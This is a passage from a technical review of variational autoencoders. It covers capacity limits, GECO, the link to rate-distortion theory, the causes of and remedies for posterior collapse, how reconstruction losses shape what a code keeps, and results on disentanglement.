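A capacity schedule heavily penalizes any difference between the rate and a target that starts near zero and rises during training. In the linear example, the code would describe only the direction of variance 4 until the target reached 0.69 nats. It would then add the direction of variance 1, followed by the direction of smallest variance at 2.08 nats. The schedule controls the order of learning as well as the final rate, but the designer still has to choose the target's final value.

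Braithwaite and Kleijn build the limit into the encoder. Its noise has the same fixed variance s² in each of d latent coordinates, and a separate penalty pushes the pooled codes towards a standard Gaussian. If the pooled codes have unit variance, the information is at most

(d/2) log₂(1/s²) bits.

With two coordinates and a noise standard deviation of 0.01, this comes to 13.3 bits per image. On MNIST, the reconstruction error on training images fell from 52.7 at 0 bits to 37.0 at 3 bits, 27.8 at 7 bits and 26.0 at 13.3 bits, so the setting works as intended. However, the guarantee depends on the scale of the pooled codes. If their variance grew to 4, each coordinate could carry one more bit. At 3 bits, Braithwaite and Kleijn had to increase the weight of the matching penalty tenfold to control the codes' scale. The number of coordinates also affected image quality. At 33 bits, five coordinates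 gave much sharper digits than two.

Rezende and Viola turn the problem round and minimise the rate subject to a limit on the reconstruction error. They argue that it is easier to say how accurate a reconstruction should be than how many nats a code should hold. Their algorithm, GECO, minimises

R + λ (squared error − κ²),

where κ² is the largest acceptable error. The multiplier λ plays the part of 1/β, up to a factor that depends on the decoder's variance, and the algorithm adjusts it during training:

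1. It computes the squared error on the current batch and subtracts κ².
2. It updates a running average of this difference, so that one unusual batch has little effect.
3. If the average is positive, the reconstructions are too poor and λ rises. If it is negative, λ falls and the rate counts for more.
4. It takes an ordinary gradient step on the encoder and decoder with the new λ.

In the linear example, limiting the total squared error to 1.25 gives a rate of 1.39 nats whatever the decoder's variance, so GECO removes the ambiguity between β and σ².

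On CIFAR-10, Rezende and Viola first trained a large model on the ELBO until its reconstructions looked perfect, then trained the same architecture with GECO to the same error. The second model had a lower average KL. They also measured the marginal KL of models with flexible encoders, and found that GECO reduced it from 725.2 to 45.3 nats on CIFAR-10 and from 182.5 to 10.3 on coloured digits. In those pairs, however, the models trained on the ELBO had lower reconstruction errors, beyond any visible difference, and far higher rates, so part of the reduction comes from requiring less detail.

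GECO replaces the choice of β with the choice of a threshold. *Efficient Iterative Amortized Inference for Learning Symmetric and Disentangled Multi-Object Representations* (2021), which uses GECO to train models of scenes with several objects, sets the threshold by hand, at −61,000 for one dataset and −4,500 for another on a log-likelihood scale. GECO was unnecessary for a third. The final objective may also no longer be the ELBO. *Learning Hierarchical Priors in VAEs* (2019) notes that the objective is guaranteed to be the ELBO only at λ = 1, and that a λ between 0 and 1 gives a scaled lower bound on the ELBO. In terms of β, the quantity −(D + βR) is still a lower bound on the log-likelihood when β is above 1, because raising β only lowers the quantity, but this is not guaranteed when β is below 1.

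### The link to rate-distortion theory

The curve in the plane depends on the particular set of networks, whereas Claude Shannon's rate-distortion function depends only on the data. It gives the smallest mutual information between an input and its reconstruction that any method can achieve while keeping the average distortion within a given limit. Engineers use it as the theoretical limit of lossy compression.

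Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) review ways of computing this function with neural networks in *A Survey of Learn-to-Compute Paradigms for Rate-Distortion-Type Problems*. One way is to train a β-VAE at many values of β. The rate is also an upper bound on the information in the reconstruction, so it cannot be less than Shannon's minimum for that distortion, and the resulting curve never lies below the true one. In the survey, β multiplies the distortion, so a large β means less compression, the opposite of the convention here.

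The survey compares this approach with two others. One trains a second network to estimate the mutual information directly. The other rewrites the problem so that it only has to learn the distribution of reconstructions. The survey tested all three on a five-dimensional Gaussian source, for which the true curve has an exact formula. All three reproduced the curve's shape, but only the variational autoencoder stayed accurate at high rates. The other two have to estimate the logarithm of an average dominated by a few very large terms, which gets harder as the rate rises.

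The Gaussian test favours the variational method because the best solution is also Gaussian. Wu and colleagues also report results for MNIST classifiers, where the label is a function of the image and the ideal trade-off between compression and prediction is again known. The variational information bottleneck was the least accurate of the three methods they compared on this task. They attribute such errors to codes whose true distribution is too complex for the simple distributions used to approximate it. For natural images the true curve is unknown, so a β-VAE gives an upper bound on the curve but doesn't show how far the bound is above it.

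Tracing the curve used to require a separate training run for each β. The survey describes a newer design, the Multi-Rate VAE, in which an auxiliary network learns how the best weights change with β, so a single run covers the whole curve.

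## When the code carries no information at all

In posterior collapse, the encoder's output q(z|x) equals the prior p(z) for every input. The code is then pure noise, and the decoder can do no better than a model without a code. The MNIST run at β = 1.10 collapsed. Collapse also happens at β = 1, often in models meant to learn an informative code, and researchers disagree about the cause.

### What counts as collapse

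The rate is zero only if the KL penalty is zero for every input that occurs. Both parts of the rate, I(X;Z) and the marginal KL, are then zero, so the code is independent of the input and the pooled codes match the prior exactly. Independence alone does not make the rate zero, since the pure-noise code in the earlier one-dimensional example had a rate of 0.807 nats.

In the standard design the rate is a sum over dimensions, so one dimension can collapse while others stay informative. Trained networks rarely reach a penalty of exactly zero. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines a dimension as (ε, δ)-collapsed if its KL penalty is below ε for at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs. The paper sets δ to 0.01, so a dimension that distinguishes one patient in a thousand from the rest still counts as collapsed.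 Another common test calls a dimension active if its mean has a variance above 0.01 across inputs. This test misses dimensions that carry information only in their noise level.

A dimension may also match the prior because the model has more dimensions than it needs. In the linear example, the model left the direction of variance 0.25 out of the code at β = 1 because encoding it would have raised the KL penalty more than it lowered the reconstruction loss. The coordinate reserved for that direction meets the definition of collapse even though nothing has gone wrong.

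A decoder can also ignore a code that does carry information. The rate is then positive, but the distortion is no lower than it would be without the code. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny and colleagues, 2019) calls this model collapse, because the true posterior p(z|x) equals the prior. The paper uses "inference collapse" for an encoder that outputs the prior, whether or not the decoder responds to z. One can detect an ignored code by shuffling the codes between inputs and checking whether the distortion changes.

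### A decoder that needs no code

*Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues, 2015) gave an early detailed account of collapse. The decoder was a recurrent network that predicted each word from the code and the preceding words. Such a network is a good language model even without a code, and in nearly all straightforward training runs the KL term went to zero.

They obtained an informative code with two changes to training, described below, but on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, the code improved the results only when the decoder was weakened. A language model without a code needed 100 nats per test sentence. The variational autoencoder needed 101, including a rate of 2, so those 2 nats reduced the distortion by only 1. When the decoder did not receive the preceding words, the total was 135 nats without a code and 125 with one,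 including a rate of 15, so each nat of rate reduced the distortion by about 1.7 nats. The code lowered the total only in this second case because, at β = 1, a nat of rate must reduce the distortion by more than one nat to do so.

Collapse can be the best solution even for a perfect optimiser. Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016) derive this in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* from the bits-back message length, −ELBO, which is −ln p(x) plus the KL divergence from the encoder to the true posterior. The average of −ln p(x) cannot be less than the entropy of the data. If the decoder models the data perfectly without z, the first term reaches that minimum on average, and the true posterior equals the prior. A Gaussian encoder can match the prior exactly, so the second term is zero. A model that uses its code might fit the data equally well, but its true posterior is usually not Gaussian, and the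 mismatch adds to the message length. With ideal networks, the ELBO does not depend on how much information the code carries, as the previous section showed, but with an imperfect encoder it favours a code that carries none.

*Mutual Information Constraints for Monte-Carlo Objectives to Prevent Posterior Collapse* (Melis, György and Blunsom, 2020) proves that a collapsed model can fit the data perfectly if and only if the data satisfy the decoder's independence assumptions. An autoregressive decoder assumes no independence, so a large enough one can always fit perfectly without using the code. A decoder that treats pixels as independent given the code cannot do this for real images, because their pixels depend on one another. This explains why collapse is most common with autoregressive decoders, but not why whole dimensions of the code also collapse in models with simple decoders.

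### Decoder noise above the data's variance

Lucas and colleagues proved that, for linear models with a Gaussian decoder of variance σ², the ELBO has no local maxima beyond those of the exact log-likelihood, which contains no KL penalty. The KL term therefore does not create the collapsed solutions in these models.

One direction of the data, with variance v, is enough to see why. If the decoder adds signal variance w² to its noise, the average log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

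−½ ln(w² + σ²) − v / (2(w² + σ²)).

From w = 0, this rises with w² only if v is greater than σ². Otherwise, the model's noise already produces at least as much variation as the data contain, so adding a signal makes the fit worse. If training also adjusts σ², it can move away from w = 0 by lowering the noise and learning the signal together.

To test whether this also holds for deep networks, Lucas and colleagues trained models with 200 latent dimensions on MNIST, with σ² either fixed or learned from different starting values. They counted a dimension as collapsed if its penalty was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of inputs.

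| Starting σ² | Collapsed, σ² fixed | Rate, σ² fixed | Collapsed, σ² learned | Rate, σ² learned | ELBO, σ² learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.9% | 28.8 | 73.8% | 73.8 | −1,022 |
| 1 | 27.4% | 125.4 | 47.9% | 106.3 | −1,011 |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 368.7 | 29.3% | 116.1 | −1,025 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 695.9 | 23.0% | 121.9 | −1,031 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 756.2 | 27.0% | 124.9 | −1,039 |

When σ² was fixed, larger values led to more collapsed dimensions, as the linear theory predicts. When σ² was learned, it always ended between 1.18 and 1.32, but the share of collapsed dimensions still depended on the starting point, which the linear theory does not predict. Deep networks therefore seem to have local optima that the linear model lacks. Among the models that learned σ², the one with the best ELBO had nearly half its dimensions collapsed, so many of those dimensions were probably unnecessary. The pattern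 was less regular on photographs of faces, where 2.5% of dimensions collapsed at a fixed σ² of 1 and 32.7% at 0.1.

### Collapse as a phase transition

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, extend the threshold to nonlinear networks with Gaussian decoders. They ask whether the collapsed solution is stable, meaning that every small change to the encoder and decoder makes the objective worse. Their criterion for stability is

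βσ² > the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix,

which is the variance of the data along their most variable direction.

The main step of the proof needs only one direction. Write the data as x = √v u, where u has variance 1. Starting from collapse, let the encoder's mean become bu and the decoder's output az, with a and b small and the encoder's noise still 1. The weighted penalty rises by βb²/2. The distortion changes by (a² − 2√v ab)/(2σ²), and the best decoder, a = √v b, lowers it by vb²/(2σ²). The net gain is

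½b² (v/σ² − β),

which is positive only if v exceeds βσ². Li and colleagues also consider nonlinear changes, by expanding them in a series of polynomials, and find that these give no easier way out.

The first test used eight-dimensional Gaussian data with a largest variance of 1 and a model with four latent coordinates. The KL term reached zero at σ² = 1, as predicted. The predicted threshold was σ² = 23.78 for greyscale CIFAR-10 images reduced to 8 × 8 pixels, and β = 22.15 for FashionMNIST with convolutional networks and σ² = 1. For both image datasets, the KL term fell to about zero near the predicted value.

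The paper's abstract describes a discontinuity in the KL divergence, but the fitted curves show the jump in its derivatives. For the Gaussian data, the fit below the threshold is

KL = 4.22σ⁴ − 8.54σ² + 4.32.

At σ² = 1 this is zero, so the KL term is continuous. Its slope jumps from −0.10 to 0, and its second derivative jumps from 8.44 to 0. In the linear example, the exact slope just below the threshold is −0.5. The fit understates this steepness because it replaces four kinks with one smooth curve. The kinks are at σ² = 1, 0.905, 0.819 and 0.741, where successive directions drop out of the code.

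Collapse can also be stable without being the best solution. The proof treats the data as Gaussian, and data with rare, large values can behave differently. Suppose x is 0 except for one input in a thousand, when it is L. Its variance v is about 0.001L². The encoder described earlier outputs a mean of 8 for the rare input and the prior otherwise. With β = 1 and σ² = 2v, twice the threshold, it has a rate of 0.032 nats and lowers the distortion by about 0.25, so it beats collapse. But small changes to a collapsed model will not lead to this encoder. The criterion also does not cover text models, whose decoders are not Gaussian.

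### An encoder that learns too late

"Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders" (He et al., 2019) proposes that collapse happens because the encoder learns more slowly than the decoder. At the start of training, the encoder's output and the true posterior are both close to the prior. The likelihood term teaches the decoder to use z, which moves the true posterior away from the prior. If the encoder does not follow quickly, the divergence between its output and the true posterior grows and lowers the ELBO. Training can then reduce this divergence by making the decoder ignore z again, which leaves the encoder with nothing to learn.

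In a model with a one-dimensional code, trained on artificial word sequences, the true posterior means of 500 inputs first spread out while the encoder's means stayed near zero. The true posterior means then returned to zero.

Their remedy leaves the objective unchanged. Before each decoder update, they train the encoder until it almost stops improving, and they return to ordinary training once the mutual information stops rising, usually within five epochs. On text from Yahoo they obtained these results, in nats per document:

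| Training method | Rate | Estimated information | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without a code | – | – | 328.0 |
| Standard ELBO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 329.0 |
| KL annealing | 0.0 | 0.0 | 328.6 |
| β = 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 328.8 |
| β = 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 328.5 |
| β = 0.4 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 328.7 |
| β = 0.2 | 19.1 | 3.3 | 332.2 |
| Extra encoder training | 5.6 | 3.0 | 328.2 |
| Extra encoder training and annealing | 5.7 | 2.9 | 326.7 |

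The extra encoder training changes neither the model nor the objective, so its effect is good evidence that the path of training matters. On Yelp reviews, the rate rose from 1.1 nats with 10 encoder updates per decoder update to 3.6 nats with 30. Training took about two to four times as long as usual. *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020) accepts the same diagnosis and proposes a remedy that takes almost no extra time, batch normalisation, which rescales network outputs within each batch.

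However, the likelihood figures do not refute Chen et al. He et al. estimated them with 500 weighted samples per input, which gives a tighter bound than the ELBO. The ELBO is exact for a collapsed model but usually looser than this estimate for an informative one. Training optimises the ELBO, and the informative models' advantage on it is therefore smaller than the table suggests.

Sampling noise may add to the problem. Melis and colleagues point out that random codes make the gradients noisy, and that the decoder can avoid this noise by ignoring the code, which biases training towards collapse.

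### Gradient imbalance and variance equalisation

Demisse (2026), in *λ-VAE*, follows the noise level of each latent dimension during training. Call the encoder's standard deviation s, to keep it apart from the decoder's σ. The KL penalty pulls s towards 1 with a force of 1/s − s, while the reconstruction term pushes it down with a force g. Their ratio is

ρ = |g| / |1/s − s|.

Where the two forces balance at s below 1, ρ equals 1. Near s = 1, the penalty's pull is about 2(1 − s). If g shrinks like (1 − s)^α with α greater than 1, g shrinks faster than the pull, so a dimension that comes close to the prior stays there. Demisse proves that in this case a dimension collapses if and only if ρ falls below some critical value during training, and argues that this case includes autoregressive decoders.

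In the linear model with pooled codes that match the prior, the best decoder gives ρ = vs²/σ². As s approaches 1, ρ tends to v/σ², so comparing ρ with 1 reproduces Li and colleagues' threshold. Here α is exactly 1, a borderline case that Demisse's result excludes. In practice the critical value was far from 1. On CIFAR-10, a cutoff of about 0.006 separated active from collapsed dimensions with 99.8% accuracy. Demisse notes that the cutoff depends on the model and dataset, so for now the ratio works better for identifying collapsed dimensions than for predicting collapse in a new model.

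The second proposed cause is an "information gap", which is how much more information the encoder's outputs μ and s carry than the sampled code does. For continuous inputs, the encoder's outputs generally carry infinite information, so the gap is infinite too. The claimed equivalence between this gap and the marginal KL comes from adding and subtracting one quantity in the familiar identity.

Demisse's remedy changes the sampling step to

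z = μ + s^λ ε, with λ ≥ 1,

but still computes the penalty from s. For s below 1, the decoder thus receives a less noisy code than the one the penalty describes. A formula sets λ for each dimension from s and a constant δ. Whenever the formula gives a λ above 1, the variance of the sampled noise is 1 − 1/δ, whatever s is. With δ = 1.01, for example, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.1. The method therefore puts a ceiling on the noise and equalises it across dimensions.

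The number of active dimensions rose from 14 to 29 out of 30 on MNIST and from 339 to 512 out of 512 on CIFAR-10. With an autoregressive decoder on CIFAR-10, it rose from 134 to 512, and a measure of how strongly the decoder responds to the code rose from 12.1 to 75.0. These results support the claim that less noise keeps dimensions in use.

The likelihood gains are less convincing, because the penalty no longer equals the rate of the sampled code. If s = 0.65 and δ = 1.01, the penalty for low noise is 0.14 nats per dimension, but it would be 1.81 for the noise actually used. Over 30 dimensions the difference is 50 nats, while the reported improvement on MNIST is 18.7. Demisse reports the ELBO because importance-weighted estimates, the kind He and colleagues used, come out too high for these models. But on average such an estimate cannot be worse than a correctly computed ELBO from the same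 samples, so if the reported ELBO looks better, it leaves out part of the rate. The bound I(X;Z) ≤ R also fails if R is the reported penalty. On Omniglot, reducing the noise also made samples from the prior worse, lowering their score from −1,776 at δ = 1.19 to −2,167 at δ = 1.01.

### How the remedies change the accounting

KL annealing, which Bowman and colleagues introduced, multiplies the penalty by a weight that rises from zero to one during training. The encoder and decoder can therefore learn to use the code before the full penalty applies. In their runs, the KL term rose sharply, dropped as the weight increased, and then recovered slowly. The final objective is the ordinary ELBO, so annealing changes only the starting point for the last stage of training. The code can still collapse if collapse is the best solution at full weight, or the nearest one. It collapsed in He and colleagues'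 runs on both text collections, and Lucas and colleagues found that their models typically collapsed again once the weight reached one. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) reports that annealing usually needs early stopping or word dropout to work.

Word dropout, the other change that Bowman and colleagues made, hides some of the preceding words from the decoder during training. The penalty stays the same, but each nat of rate reduces distortion more. Word dropout also weakens the language model. The version given no preceding words needed 125 nats per sentence instead of 101.

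Free bits, a method from *Improving Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow* (2016), makes the first few nats free throughout training. The objective replaces the KL term of each dimension, or group of dimensions, with

max(KL, k),

where k is the allowance. *Conditional Variational Autoencoder for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) applies the same formula to the whole code. Below k, the model gains nothing by reducing the rate further, so the penalty no longer pushes it to zero. But the allowance covers marginal KL as well as information, and a model can spend it on a code of pure noise that does not match the prior. The gradient of the penalty also switches on abruptly at k, and Lucas and colleagues cite reports of unstable training.

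*Preventing Posterior Collapse with delta-VAEs* (2019) describes the δ-VAE, which keeps the rate above zero by using encoder and prior distributions whose KL divergence can never fall below a "committed rate" δ. The simplest choice is two Gaussians with different fixed variances. If the encoder's variance is 0.25 and the prior's is 1, the rate is at least 0.318 nats per dimension.

This minimum does not guarantee any information, because an encoder with a constant mean of zero also has a rate of 0.318 nats. It does let the encoder add information with a smaller increase in rate at first. If the means follow a Gaussian with variance a² across inputs, raising a² slightly adds rate and information in the ratio a² + 0.25 to 1. The rate therefore starts out rising a quarter as fast as the information, and the two rise equally fast when the pooled codes have variance 1. An earlier text model by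 Xu and Durrett also fixed the spread of the encoder's distribution, which made its KL term constant. When *Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation* (2018) reproduced that model, the reconstruction scores held up but the generated sentences were poor.

A β below 1 reduces the penalty on every nat of rate throughout training. In the Yahoo results, β = 0.8 was not low enough to prevent collapse, and β = 0.2 produced a rate of 19.1 nats but a worse likelihood than no code at all. Because the reduced penalty also applies to the marginal KL, not all of that rate was information. He et al. estimated only 3.3 nats, though the true amount may be higher. On Omniglot, their information estimates stayed near 3.9 nats while the rate rose from 10 to 70, which looks like the small-batch ceiling described earlier. On the same dataset, β = 0.8 gave a slightly better likelihood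 than the ELBO, 89.2 against 89.4 nats, while β = 0.2 gave 106.0.

### Penalising only the marginal KL

Since the rate is the sum of the information and the marginal KL, an objective can drop the charge on information and keep the rest. Lotfi Rezaabad and Vishwanath (2019), in *Learning Representations by Maximizing Mutual Information in Variational Autoencoders*, add a reward αI(X;Z) to the usual objective. In the notation used here, training then minimises

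D + βR − αI(X;Z) = D + (β − α) I(X;Z) + β × marginal KL.

When α = β, the objective penalizes only the mismatch between the pooled codes and the prior, not the information the codes carry. Adversarial autoencoders do this by training a second network to distinguish codes from draws from the prior, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. InfoVAE gives the information and the mismatch separate weights. According to Lotfi Rezaabad and Vishwanath, it works best when it measures the mismatch with the maximum mean discrepancy, a comparison of averages that the variational fair autoencoder also uses.

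Their method estimates the information with an additional network. On MNIST they used β = 1 with α = 10 or 20, so the objective gave a net reward of 9 or 19 nats for each nat of estimated information. Their plots show the codes of different digits in separate clusters, whereas a standard variational autoencoder mixed them near the centre. This supports the claim that the reward produces more informative codes, although a reward that large does much more than cancel the penalty on information.

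These objectives have two drawbacks. First, the pooled distribution is hard to compare with the prior in high dimensions. Rosca and colleagues found that classifiers underestimate the mismatch there, so a code can appear to match the prior when it does not. Second, the objective no longer bounds the likelihood or limits information. An encoder can shrink the noise around each mean while keeping the pooled codes close to a standard Gaussian, which increases both the rate and the mutual information without penalty.

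## Which information the penalty removes first

The KL penalty weights every nat equally, whatever it describes. At a given rate, the best code therefore holds the details that reduce distortion most per nat, and a heavier penalty first removes those that reduce it least per nat. Because the reconstruction loss measures distortion, the choice of loss determines what the code contains.

### How the loss ranks details

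In the linear example, the directions of the data dropped out of the code in order of variance because squared error gave them equal weight. Suppose instead that errors in a direction with variance v carry a weight w. If m is the mean squared error left in that direction, training minimises

wm + (β/2) ln(v/m).

The best error is m = β/(2w), and the code uses the direction only if wv is greater than β/2. As β increases, the direction with the smallest product of weight and variance therefore drops out first. If the loss gives weight 20 to the direction of variance 0.25 and weight 1 to the direction of variance 4, the products are 5 and 4, so the direction of variance 4 drops out first.

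Squared error over pixels gives more weight to large objects. *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces* (2018) describes a β-VAE trained on images of two balls, with a target rate that rose gradually to 12. According to the paper, such a model first encodes the position of the larger ball, because getting it wrong adds more to the reconstruction error, and adds the smaller ball once the rate is high enough.

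A code can also lose a property that it has enough bits to store. *A Review of Change of Variable Formulas for Generative Modeling* (2023) shows MNIST digits compressed to codes of different sizes. At 4 bits or less, the decoded images do not preserve the digit's label, which would take only 3.32 bits. Training minimised reconstruction error, so the bits presumably encode coarse features that digits of different classes share.

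Frequency matters too, because the distortion is an average over the data. D'Amato, Lancia and Pezzulo (2025), in *The geometry of efficient codes*, trained β-VAEs on small images with one vertical line in the upper half and one in the lower half, each in one of 13 positions. At a target rate of 10 nats, a separate latent dimension tracked each line. At 0.3 nats, the model merged similar images into four prototypes, with each line either on the left or on the right. Telling four equally common prototypes apart takes 1.39 nats, so the noisy codes for different prototypes must have overlapped a great deal.

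They then changed the data so that images with the lower line on the left were ten times as common as the others. At 0.3 nats, the code recorded the lower line's position only for the common images. For a rare image, the decoder drew the line at position 3, in the middle of the common range. The code exposed the rare patient in the earlier example, but here it omitted what set the rare images apart. The outcome depends on how much distortion leaving the rare inputs out of the code would cause.

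Adding a classification loss changed the ranking again. D'Amato and colleagues trained the autoencoder together with a classifier that judged whether the upper line was level with the lower one or to its left, and 0.3 nats were enough for an F1 score of 0.8 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms). A task with 25 classes of line positions needed 10 nats for the same score. Joint training solved all four tasks, but linear classifiers using codes trained only for reconstruction failed on one.

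### Perceptual and adversarial losses

Developers of image models now often combine squared error with losses that use other neural networks. A perceptual loss compares features that a recognition network computes from the original and from the reconstruction. An adversarial loss uses a discriminator, a network trained to tell real images from generated ones. In *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents*, Strano, Cerovaz and colleagues (2026) study how these losses affect the code.

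Their theory uses Shannon's rate-distortion function, written R_d(Δ) for a loss d whose average must not exceed Δ. They call a loss d₂ weaker than d₁ if, for every original x and reconstruction x̂,

d₂(x, x̂) ≤ c·d₁(x, x̂) + b,

with constants c > 0 and b ≥ 0. Any method that keeps the average of d₁ within Δ then keeps the average of d₂ within cΔ + b. The second limit therefore admits every method that the first one does, and possibly more, so the least information needed cannot be higher:

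R_d₂(cΔ + b) ≤ R_d₁(Δ).

For a perceptual loss, the proof assumes that changing an image by some distance changes its features by at most L times that distance. The squared feature error is then at most L² times the squared pixel error, so the perceptual loss is weaker with c = L² and b = 0. This comparison depends on the units. L is determined by the image change that affects the features most, and if that change affects them far more than other changes do, the limit L²Δ is very loose for those other changes.

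For the adversarial loss, Strano and colleagues subtract the discriminator's score for the reconstruction from its score for the original, then add a constant that keeps the result from going negative. They prove that this loss is also weaker than squared error, but the result is nearly trivial because the theorem covers only loss limits at least as large as the constant. A decoder that always outputs the highest-scoring image meets all of those limits without any information about the input, so the required rate is zero throughout the theorem's range.

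Another theorem gives a condition under which the required rate is strictly lower. Suppose an input consists of two independent standard Gaussian numbers. If the loss ignores the second number, achieving an average squared error of 0.25 requires 0.693 nats. If the loss counts both, keeping their total error to 0.25 requires 2.079 nats, because the representation must also carry information about the second number.

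None of this proves that a trained autoencoder's rate will fall at a fixed β, as the paper itself points out, so Strano and colleagues tested it. They minimised

B(λ × neural loss + (1 − λ) × squared error) + βR,

with λ at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and β at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. B is a balancer that rescales the gradient of each loss, so that λ sets the share each one contributes. Without it, a neural loss with larger values would act like a smaller β. The tests covered two architectures, one with a single code vector and one with the spatial grid of codes common in latent diffusion. They used photographs of faces from CelebA and varied scenes and objects from Tiny-ImageNet, with two perceptual losses and one adversarial loss.

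In every configuration tested, the rate at a fixed β fell as λ grew. The balancer does not seem to explain this, because the rate was lowest for the neural loss on its own. The balancer could lower the rate for mixtures, since two gradients that point in different directions give a mixture weaker than either alone, which amounts to a higher β. A greater perceptual share also gave sharper reconstructions with more recognisable faces.

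However, Strano and colleagues measured the KL term without estimating the marginal KL separately, so part of any fall in it could come from the marginal KL rather than from mutual information. Their claim that the codes store less information is still plausible, given the theory for perceptual losses.

Blau and Michaeli had already shown in 2019 that requiring realistic output can raise the rate needed for a given pixel error. This is compatible with the result of Strano and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict. Blau and Michaeli added a requirement to an existing limit on pixel error, whereas Strano and colleagues replaced part of the pixel loss.

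### The same rate, spread differently

Two codes can have the same rate but distribute their precision differently across dimensions. If the pooled codes match the prior, a two-dimensional code with noise variances of 1/16 and 1 has a rate of 1.386 nats, with all the information in the first dimension. A code with a noise variance of 1/4 in both dimensions has the same rate, with the information divided equally between them.

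To compare losses at equal rates, Strano and colleagues adjusted β during training with a version of GECO, described earlier, until the rate reached a target of 20, 60, 100 or 140. For each input, they computed the variance of ln σ² across the latent dimensions. This variance is 1.92 for the first code above and zero for the second.

At every target rate, the measure fell as the neural share of the loss grew. The effect was small at a target rate of 20, where nearly all the noise was close to the prior's and there was little precision to redistribute. The effect also appeared in CelebA models with both perceptual and adversarial losses, and in the second architecture on Tiny-ImageNet with a perceptual loss.

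For a linear decoder that copies the code, the best noise variance has an exact formula. If errors in a dimension have weight c, it is

σ² = β/(β + 2c),

so costlier errors lead to less noise. Squared error weights all pixels equally, but natural images vary mostly along a few directions, and a code trained on pixels concentrates its precision there. Strano and colleagues argue that perceptual features discard many pixel differences and so even out the value of the dimensions.

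The 16-dimensional toy model confirms that a loss can change the noise profile while the rate stays fixed. But in this model the loss with equal weights produces the even code, the reverse of the result in trained networks. The toy model omits the uneven variation of real images, so it cannot explain the direction of the effect. The matched-rate runs also do not show which properties of a face each code kept. Training classifiers to predict hair colour or pose from the codes could test this directly.

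### One dimension for each factor

A code is disentangled if each latent dimension tracks one of the factors that produced the data, such as the direction a face points or its skin tone. Higgins and colleagues, who introduced the β-VAE in 2017, claimed that a β above 1 encourages this. The dimensions of the standard Gaussian prior are independent, so a heavier penalty for departing from the prior should make the dimensions of the code independent too. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) note in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* that a β high enough to disentangle the code often makes reconstructions worse, because the code carries less information about the input.

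Burgess and colleagues attributed the effect to limited capacity. When little information can pass, the model encodes the factor that most reduces the reconstruction error, and it adds others as the limit rises. They proposed the capacity schedule described earlier so that the model would learn one factor at a time. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) argues that a hand-made schedule is hard to control and may harm disentanglement on some datasets. It also calls finding the best β practically intractable, and uses a diffusion model to increase the information automatically.

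Other researchers asked which part of the penalty makes the coordinates independent. Let q(z_j) be the pooled distribution of coordinate j alone. If the prior's coordinates are independent, adding and subtracting the logarithm of the product of the q(z_j) splits the marginal KL in two:

KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) = KL(q(z) ‖ Π q(z_j)) + Σ KL(q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j)).

The first term on the right is the total correlation, which measures the dependence among the coordinates and is zero only when they are independent. The second sums each coordinate's mismatch with the prior. The rate is therefore the mutual information plus these two terms, and raising β penalises all three. *FAVAE* (2019) reviews this split and credits the disentanglement in β-TCVAE, a 2018 variant, to a lower total correlation. β-TCVAE puts extra weight on only that term, so it need not penalise useful information more heavily. It estimates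 the term from minibatches, with some bias. FactorVAE, another 2018 variant, uses an adversarial network instead.

Independent coordinates do not necessarily match the true factors. Take two Gaussian coordinates with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Their total correlation is 0.511 nats, and each one matches the prior on its own. Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes the coordinates independent, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2, so the 0.511 nats move to the second term, the summed divergence of the individual coordinates from the prior. If the pooled codes already follow a standard Gaussian, both terms are zero at every rotation, including rotations that mix the true factors completely.

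### The impossibility result and the large study

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this problem is general. If the data come from two or more independent factors with a joint density, infinitely many invertible transformations of the factors make every new coordinate depend on every old one while keeping the distribution of the coordinates the same. For Gaussian factors, a rotation can do this. For other factors, one can stretch each coordinate until it is Gaussian, rotate, and undo the stretching.

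A decoder that first reverses the transformation produces the same data from the mixed coordinates. The data therefore cannot distinguish the original coordinates from the mixed ones, and a representation learned from the data alone cannot be disentangled with respect to both. Disentanglement requires assumptions about the model and the data. The theorem does not establish whether the assumptions built into ordinary networks suit ordinary images.

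Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, combining six methods, including β-VAE, β-TCVAE and FactorVAE, with six penalty strengths, seven datasets and 50 random seeds. All the models used the same convolutional architecture. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, which often led a model with a poor setting to score higher than one with a good setting.

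The study found no reliable way to choose a model without labels. Reconstruction error, the KL term and the ELBO did not consistently predict the scores. Settings chosen on one dataset and applied to another did at least as well as randomly chosen settings in 59.3% of trials when the same score was used for both datasets, and in 54.9% when the scores differed. Testing only six strengths per method may have missed better settings, but a practitioner without labels would have no way to recognise those either.

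In the same study, the total correlation of the sampled codes generally fell as the penalty grew, while that of their means, which most users keep, generally rose. Collapsed dimensions could explain part of this. If two means have standard deviations of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9, their total correlation is 0.83 nats. Adding independent noise with variance 1 reduces the correlation to about 0.009, which hides the dependence almost entirely.

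### Why the axes line up at all

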